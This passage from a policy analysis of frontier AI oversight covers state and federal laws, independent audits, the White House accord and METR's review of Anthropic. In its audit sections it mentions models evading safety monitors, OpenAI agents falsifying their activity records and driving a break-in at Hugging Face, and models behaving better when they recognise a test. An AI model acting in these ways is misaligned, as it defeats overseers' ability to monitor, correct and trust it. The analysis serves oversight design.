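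In every law of this kind, the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, a problem identified in the same letter. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The EU has made some progress. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The EU's cybersecurity agency has also gained access to GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and is testing both.

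### Can companies lower their own standard?

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, points out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. Critics conclude that a company can promise little, or promise more and back out when the promise becomes inconvenient. The usual answer is that a published promise is now legally binding, so a company can no longer abandon it without consequences.

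A case from before SB 53 shows what the law changes. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in a published framework that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Model Republic replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents.

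In 2025 xAI risked only criticism. Under SB 53, a covered company that did the same with a covered model could face a lawsuit, and a judge would decide whether the coding exception was real. The answer to the critics is therefore correct about broken promises, but it does not address weak ones. xAI got into trouble because it had published a precise number that outsiders could check, and a cautious lawyer would now advise a company to leave such numbers out.

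Companies can also weaken a plan after publishing it. In California, a developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't need the state's approval, and the 30 days start when it makes the change. A company could relax a threshold on Monday, release a model that fails the old threshold on Tuesday and publish the new plan four weeks later. A prosecutor might argue that the published version remained binding in the meantime, but that isn't clear from the act. The company would still have to justify the change publicly, which could deter one that cares about its reputation.

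The developer also has a say in when it must report. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but it asks the developer to describe in its own framework how it decides which changes are substantial. Model Republic describes a case in which users apparently had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days while the company cited its evaluation of the model's predecessor. Such a release could be lawful if the developer defined minor updates broadly enough.

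Even a strong promise has little effect if nobody can tell whether the company kept it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both complaints against OpenAI fit this prediction, since they came from a nonprofit reading public documents, a method that can reveal a missing assessment but not a false one.

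Singer and colleagues are more optimistic. They call SB 53 a critical first step that lets government bodies verify companies' claims, and they see California's early decisions about how much detail to require in frameworks as crucial. But they want the state to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. They warn that California will have to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, which could dramatically speed up progress. A framework that a company must review only once a year would then be a poor safeguard. Some contributors to their report have since joined AI companies, and one now works for the California agency that receives reports under SB 53.

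In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also said that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to another article in Fortune (2026).

As written, the European rules deal with poor safety frameworks better than California's do. In California, a company that follows a poor framework has complied with the duty to follow it. In the EU, Article 55 separately requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a poor framework can itself be evidence of a breach. The Commission will need staff who can recognise a poor framework, and it must be willing to reject one.

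California could close some of the gaps without writing detailed technical rules. It could make developers publish any change to a safety plan before relying on it, and hold each model to the version of the plan in force when the company began assessing it. It could also require each plan to state, for every threshold, what the company will measure, what result triggers action and what the company must then do. Companies would still choose their own numbers, but their commitments would be specific enough for others to tell whether they had broken them.

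## Independent audits

Regulators get most of their information about whether a company follows its safety plan from the company itself. In an independent audit, an outside body with access to confidential material checks instead. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and in September 2026 six large companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors. The effect of both measures depends mostly on what the auditors may see and whom they may tell.

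### From criteria to follow-up

An auditor first needs criteria, which are checkable statements of what the company should be doing. They can come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. For example, the company described earlier promised to install a second monitor before releasing any model that evades its monitors in more than 1% of test runs. An auditor can check whether the company kept that promise, but a promise to "take monitoring seriously" would be too vague to test.

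The auditor and the company then agree on the scope. A narrow audit covers one model, often one about to be released. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company, because an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company's risks. A developer usually has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who checks only the product may miss the most dangerous of them. Strong security on a public service is also weak evidence that the servers where the company trains its models and stores their weights are secure.

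A company-wide audit covers computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that the company did not disclose, and decision records show who approved a release and what they knew at the time.

To check the promise about the second monitor, the auditor needs access to the model, the monitor, the test logs and the record of the release decision, as well as interviews with the staff who ran the tests. Companies worry about leaks, so auditors may have to work on the company's premises or in a *clean room*, an isolated environment like those companies use to examine each other's secrets before a merger. The clean room should also prevent the company from watching the auditor's tests, because a company that saw them could train its next model to pass them.

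Suppose the company reported that its model evaded the monitors in 8 of 1,000 runs, or 0.8%. In an interview, an engineer tells the auditor that the team threw out another 200 runs as faulty. The auditor reads the logs of those runs, finds that the runs were valid and counts 7 more evasions. The true result is 15 in 1,200, or 1.25%, so the company should have added a second monitor before releasing the model. Neither the published figures nor a fresh test of the model would have revealed the discarded runs.

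Before finishing, the auditor lets the company correct factual errors, but not negotiate the conclusion. The report states the scope, the findings, the reasons for them and how much confidence they deserve. Brundage and colleagues would give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, while the public might get a summary or a redacted copy. The auditor should later return to check that the company has installed the second monitor and that it works.

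Audit findings should also expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated checks would cover settings that can change daily. If the company replaced its monitor a month after the audit, the finding about the old one would expire.

### Four levels of assurance

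Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to indicate how much trust an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor accepts many of the company's statements without verifying them, while at the highest level it assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Time and access | What it can establish | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
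| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents | That standard tests found no glaring fault in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, computing records, past incidents, full safety cases, interviews across the company | Whether the company followed its policies in the areas examined; carelessness; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
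| AAL-3, high | Years; the internals of every model, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

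Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The cost estimates are very uncertain. Several contributors work for groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the demand for audits.

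Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to independent audits. The state laws begin to apply in full at $500 million in revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost a company of that size 0.2% of its revenue.

An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public product would almost certainly have missed the danger that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of the agents' activity came from an unreleased research model. An AAL-2 audit could have found that OpenAI's monitoring programs weren't running on its cybersecurity evaluations, if the auditor had looked at how the company tested models as well as how it released them.

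An audit could also have examined how staff responded to alerts, though sampling might have missed the important one, from 27 June. If there had been 40 alerts and the auditor had read 10 at random, the chance of missing it would have been 75%. An auditor would do better to choose alerts by what the agents had done rather than by how seriously staff had taken them.

The levels are designed mainly around deception by the company, but a model can also corrupt the evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified parts of their activity records. An AAL-2 auditor could therefore reach a wrong conclusion from the logs of an honest company. Brundage and colleagues leave tamper-evident logging across the whole infrastructure until AAL-4. Companies whose agents have already altered records should protect at least their logs of agent activity in this way much sooner.

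### The duty in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill's independence rules as they stood shortly before the governor signed it. The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the materials it reasonably needs. The two could disagree about what the auditor reasonably needs, for example whether that includes the logs of a research model the developer doesn't plan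 to release.

According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive the results. A publication deadline would be an improvement. An auditor with access to the test logs could reveal a false assessment, which outsiders can rarely detect from a company's public documents.

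The audit criteria are weak because the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Illinois law, which mainly requires the developer to write a plan and follow it. An auditor who thinks the plan is too weak may have no violation to report. In the example above, the auditor could catch the company only because its plan specified a figure of 1%. A company that had promised "appropriate monitoring" would probably have passed. The audit requirement therefore strengthens the case for making developers include measurable commitments in their safety plans.

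### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on frontier models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI. The accord gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

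| Layer | What the company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment; make sure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
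| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the three groups above and make sure that the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The design is sensible, and its explicit mention of hacking addresses the failures of the summer. The board committee also matters, because a committee that hears directly from an auditor may learn about problems that managers have missed or played down. At OpenAI, warnings reached on-call staff and incident leaders, who didn't recognise what they meant.

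However, each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will check against. The company also writes those standards itself. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having tested its controls.

The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and calls it a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force overseeing the accord has no statutory authority.

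Trump expects the accord to work through reputation. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, and he expected the companies to police one another (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Reputation can be a strong incentive for companies that sell to banks and hospitals. But customers and competitors can react to a bad audit only if they hear about it. The auditor reports to the board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

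Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. It also quotes the accord: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." If Congress codified them, the most valuable additions would be a completion date and a duty to send the full report to a public authority. Some federal bills would go further and create verification bodies.

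Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, so even full compliance would leave out two large American developers.

### What METR obtained from Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for control because faster progress leaves less time to check whether existing safeguards will work on the next model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

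METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

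Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) sets out terms that let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

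That is a reasonable justification, since publishing research secrets could speed up the race that worries people. But the company under examination still decided what the public could see. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they have to take on trust. Every audit contract should include this right, because otherwise a company could remove the basis for a finding without readers knowing.

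The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

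In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody could have reached that view from the public report alone. METR could publish this small disagreement, but had no power to make Anthropic reassess the threshold.

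METR has criticised Anthropic before without losing its access. In May 2026 METR found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small survey whose questions weren't detailed enough. In March, METR had reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including what Anthropic proposed to remove from the public version. These reviews are good evidence that a voluntary arrangement can produce unwelcome findings, but weaker evidence about companies that would never have invited METR in.

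The autumn assessment resembled AAL-2 in time and access. But METR studied one question and wasn't testing whether Anthropic's controls worked, so the assessment was much narrower than the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

### The lesson of Enron

Many proposals for AI audits come from finance, where outside auditors have long checked the accounts of listed companies. The accord's four layers closely resemble the arrangement in a large American company: managers run financial controls, an internal audit team checks them, an outside firm examines them and a committee of the board oversees the process.

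Financial auditing also shows the danger of auditors depending on their clients for income. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing both if it upset Enron. American accountants mostly oversaw their own profession until 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, inspects their work and can punish them.

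AI auditing is closer to financial auditing before 2002. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could start work quickly and would have the technical knowledge, but accountants also had the technical knowledge and still tolerated conflicts of interest.

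### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, as in finance, the audited company hires the auditor. The state bans fees that depend on the result, which removes the crudest incentive to favor the client, but an auditor may still go easy on a client to be hired again the next year. Brundage and colleagues think such a ban is not enough and want companies to move away from paying their auditors directly before the industry grows much larger.

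Financial regulators often limit how much of an audit firm's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Frontier AI has too few companies for that to work easily. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or audit firms that also do other work.

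A public body could instead collect a levy from all large developers, choose an auditor for each company from an approved list and pay the auditor a fixed fee. The auditor would then have no reason to please the company. The best evidence for this approach comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging whether a monitor will catch a clever model.

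Pooled funding doesn't remove every form of dependence. METR took no money from Anthropic, yet it still relied on the company to give it access and to approve what it published. For AI auditors, a legal right of access may matter more than who pays them. When a client withholds evidence that financial auditors need, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and investors treat that as a serious warning. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions too when a company refuses access without a good reason. Publishing those conclusions would give companies a reason to grant access even without a court order.

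### Finding enough auditors

An AI auditor needs to understand model testing, computer security and company management, and some risks also require specialists in fields such as biology. Many people with these skills work for the developers or own shares in them. Excluding all of them would leave too few auditors, but letting them judge their former employers would undermine the results. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. Recent employees could still work on narrow technical questions if the auditor disclosed their interests.

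METR's autumn assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time, and covered one question. If audits at six companies covered ten subjects each and every subject took as long, they would need about 32 specialists working full-time for a year. That is a large number for a field in which few people have done such work, though it would be small for an accounting firm. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will probably compete for the same few groups, or turn to large accounting firms that know how to run an audit but have little experience with frontier models. The specialist groups and accounting firms could work together, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole audit.

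Accreditation would help buyers and regulators recognise competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, whose standards the government would approve. Strict requirements would shrink the already small pool of auditors, but lax ones would attract firms that mainly fill in checklists. Illinois has until 2028 to find a balance, while the companies in the accord gave themselves less than a month, and that extra time makes Illinois's late start easier to defend.

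### Checking facts without agreed standards

AI auditors have no generally accepted equivalent of the detailed rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Technical standards bodies are still developing such rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1, but it covers matters such as access, independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, and gives auditors no basis for deciding how often a monitor may fail.

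Auditors can check facts without an industry standard. For example, they can check OpenAI's statement that it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, or find out whether a company left out unfavourable test runs. They can't yet certify in the same way that a company's controls are good enough, because nobody has agreed on what that means. Early audits should therefore concentrate on factual claims and on whether a company kept its promises. Where auditors judge a control too weak, they should explain why and present the judgement as their own.

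Factual claims about AI models are harder to confirm than those in finance. A financial auditor can ask a bank how much money a client has in its account, but most records of an AI model's training and behavior come from the developer itself. Cloud providers could sometimes confirm how much computing power a company used, which would help expose hidden training runs, but they couldn't confirm how the model behaved.

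### False comfort and auditors' liability

A certificate could do harm by making people trust a system more than the evidence justifies. Enron's investors would have been more careful if nobody had approved its accounts. The danger is greatest at AAL-1, where an auditor may truthfully report finding no evidence of a dangerous capability after three weeks of tests, and a customer may take this to mean that the model is safe.

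Prominently stating the audit's assurance level and limits would help, as would withdrawing the certificate when the model or its safeguards change, but neither would do much about a careless auditor. Investors can sometimes sue a financial auditor whose negligence cost them money, and lawmakers could make AI auditors liable in a similar way. In the example of the second monitor, an auditor who never asked about discarded runs might have to pay for part of the damage if the model later evaded its only monitor.

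Auditors are already scarce, and too much liability would drive some away, because a serious cyberattack could cause losses far greater than a small nonprofit could pay. Those that stayed would qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could use them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a limited legal protection, or *safe harbour*, that would cover auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice but leave careless ones liable.

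For now, a court can't easily decide whether an auditor followed best practice, because the profession has barely begun to write it down. Legislators could fill part of the gap with a short list of minimum steps. An auditor would have to interview the staff who ran the tests, examine any results the company excluded, confirm that the tested model is the one in use and name any evidence the company withheld. Auditors who missed a flaw would be legally protected if they had taken these steps, but not otherwise.

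## Government approval before release

An auditor can report that a model's safeguards are too weak, but the company may release the model anyway. Under *release approval*, or licensing, a developer needs a public authority's permission to release a model. No American law requires this for AI. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would have the government or licensed outsiders examine frontier models, and one of the bills would require formal approval. Federal agencies already review some models before release, with the developers' consent.

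### How an approval gate works

If the law requires 45 days' notice, a company that wants to release a model on 15 April must notify the authority and give it access to the model by 1 March. The authority may send questions to the model while it runs on the company's machines, or it may receive a complete copy. It then tests the model, compares the results with a legal standard, and approves the release, approves it with conditions or refuses it. A company that disagrees can appeal, usually to a court.

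The law must also specify what happens if the authority has not decided by 15 April. If the company may then release the model, an understaffed authority will approve models by default. If the company must wait, the authority can block a model by doing nothing.

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes the Secure AI Act, a bill that would require government access to AI models before release without giving anyone the power to block them. Senator Mark Warner proposed it in July 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access at least 21 days before release, including the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would share guidance, but the company could ignore it and release the model before testing finished. A company that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, which is less than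 2% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion a year.

The bill covers any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, very well on tasks that pose serious national risks. Like any capability threshold, this could leave a developer unsure for some time whether the law applies.

Another Warner bill would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. Opponents blocked it in the Senate on 29 September, the same day the White House and six companies signed their voluntary accord.

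### From the 2023 proposals to aircraft certification

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for approval in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building. They also wanted a means of enforcement, which might include licences to deploy the most capable models.

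OpenAI openly supported licensing that year, but political support then moved away from strict rules and towards published safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The idea of licensing survived in Congress, where Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would make developers submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

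In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a proposal modelled on aircraft certification. In the United States, a manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The manufacturer does most of the testing and has to show that the design meets published standards. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must have an expected rate of less than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody could test for a rate that low directly, so the manufacturer has to make an argument much like a safety case.

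Aircraft certification puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the product best. It also covers later changes and lets the regulator ground a design that proves unsafe. But aviation standards grew out of decades of accident investigations, and AI has nothing comparable. An AI model, unlike an aircraft, can also recognise a test and behave better during it. Aircraft do little harm before they fly, but AI can do harm before release, as when a model still in testing drove the attack on Hugging Face.

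Aviation also shows how approval can fail. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had treated the aircraft as a new version of a 1960s design and had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing employees. Boeing made an automatic flight-control system more powerful late in development, and the FAA did not fully understand the change. AI developers also release new versions of older models, so an approval law would need to require people who don't work for the developer to assess whatever has changed.

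### The review that already happens

In early June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing. According to King & Spalding, developers may provide their most advanced models for cybersecurity review up to 30 days before a planned release. The legal basis is the developer's consent, because an executive order instructs federal agencies and can't create a licensing requirement by itself, and Congress has passed no law that requires approval for AI models.

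Companies may find it hard to refuse, whatever the order says about consent. A company that sells to federal agencies or needs their permission to export has good reason not to release a model over the government's objection. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

In August Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators questioned how the administration was using this influence. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazard and its standards for judging national security risk opaque. The senators belong to the opposition party, but they point to a real weakness of informal review. A company can't prepare for a standard it hasn't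 seen, and it has no formal decision to challenge in court. Approval under a statute could therefore protect developers as well as restrict them.

Much depends on the agency that does the testing. The Commerce Department's centre for evaluating advanced AI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after earlier being called CAISI and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute. In November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this had raised concerns about the centre's independence.

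The report doesn't show that anyone changed a test result. But if CAISSI found a model dangerous, its developer could now suspect a political motive, and the public could suspect one behind a favourable finding. The main bills in Congress would not remove this problem, because they put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. Publishing the standards in advance and giving written reasons for each decision would at least make political interference easier to detect.

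### Three bills with different gates

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for frontier AI. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the first, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the second, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. It is the only one of the three with support from both parties.

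| Proposal | Who examines the model | How the government can stop it | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce can issue an emergency order | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | Commerce can block a dangerous model | Remain in force |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The company needs approval before release | Remain in force |
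| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce can block release of an unacceptably dangerous model | Remain in force |

Only MONITOR would create a full licensing system. Under FRONTIER, a company could release a model without permission unless the government acted to stop it. The difference matters most when evidence is uncertain, because the model would stay off the market under MONITOR but could go on sale under FRONTIER.

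#### The standard

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Two competent assessors could differ by that much, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of an event that has never happened. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and estimates of its usefulness will usually come mainly from the developer.

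The July version leaves verifiers to propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Commerce Department would approve these when it licensed them. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. Under SAFE, the government would write standards that models must meet. It could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest bill for these reasons. (It would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.)

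Government standards would be easier to enforce than a weighing of benefits and risks, if the agency could write good ones. Basic precautions, such as keeping monitors on during risky tests, would be a sensible start. A single number for acceptable catastrophic risk would look more precise than current tests can support.

#### Internal use and coverage

SAFE's evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. This is SAFE's greatest advantage for controlling models that can get around their limits, though a company could argue that an evaluation like OpenAI's in July doesn't count as deployment.

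FRONTIER's verifiers would also assess the risks of internal use, with reports at least every six months. That schedule could easily miss a model that a company trains, uses and replaces between two reports. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for new containment language in the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

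The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its verifiers would assess only developers that have revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If more of the most capable models fell below the compute threshold, as some of Anthropic's already have, Congress would have to pass a new law before the regulator could cover them.

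#### When the duties would start

If Congress passed the July version of FRONTIER on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write rules for licensing verifiers. If it licensed the first one at the end of November, the largest developers would have until the end of November 2028 to hire one. A delay in licensing would push that deadline back.

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, or on 1 September 2028 in this example, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay SAFE's biggest problem. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall about fifteenfold in 18 months. An agency needs time to hire people and write rules, but it could require notice and access to the models much sooner, while it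 worked out the standards.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

### State laws and the federal floor

Members of Congress have argued about state laws almost as much as about safety. The first Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version of FRONTIER was narrower, targeting the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but not laws that protect children or apply to businesses in general.

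*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The patchwork is small so far, because one detailed safety framework can satisfy all three states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping override would do more harm than the rest would do good.

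In September the dispute moved to the Senate. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. Two days after Stan's article, 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), signed a letter asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

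The later bills moved towards the letter's position on state law. Rep. Sara Jacobs called SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Leaving state laws in force would prevent a gap while the federal system is being built. If federal law overrode them at once but its own duties began 18 months later, developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime than they have today.

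The case for federal control is stronger for the release decision itself. If several states each required approval, a company would have to wait for the slowest, and one state could in effect keep a model from the whole country. Congress could reserve release approval for the federal government and still let states require stricter safety plans, audits and reports.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that outside evaluators would assess developers, as under FRONTIER, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe.

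To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal court for an order and explain in detail why the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

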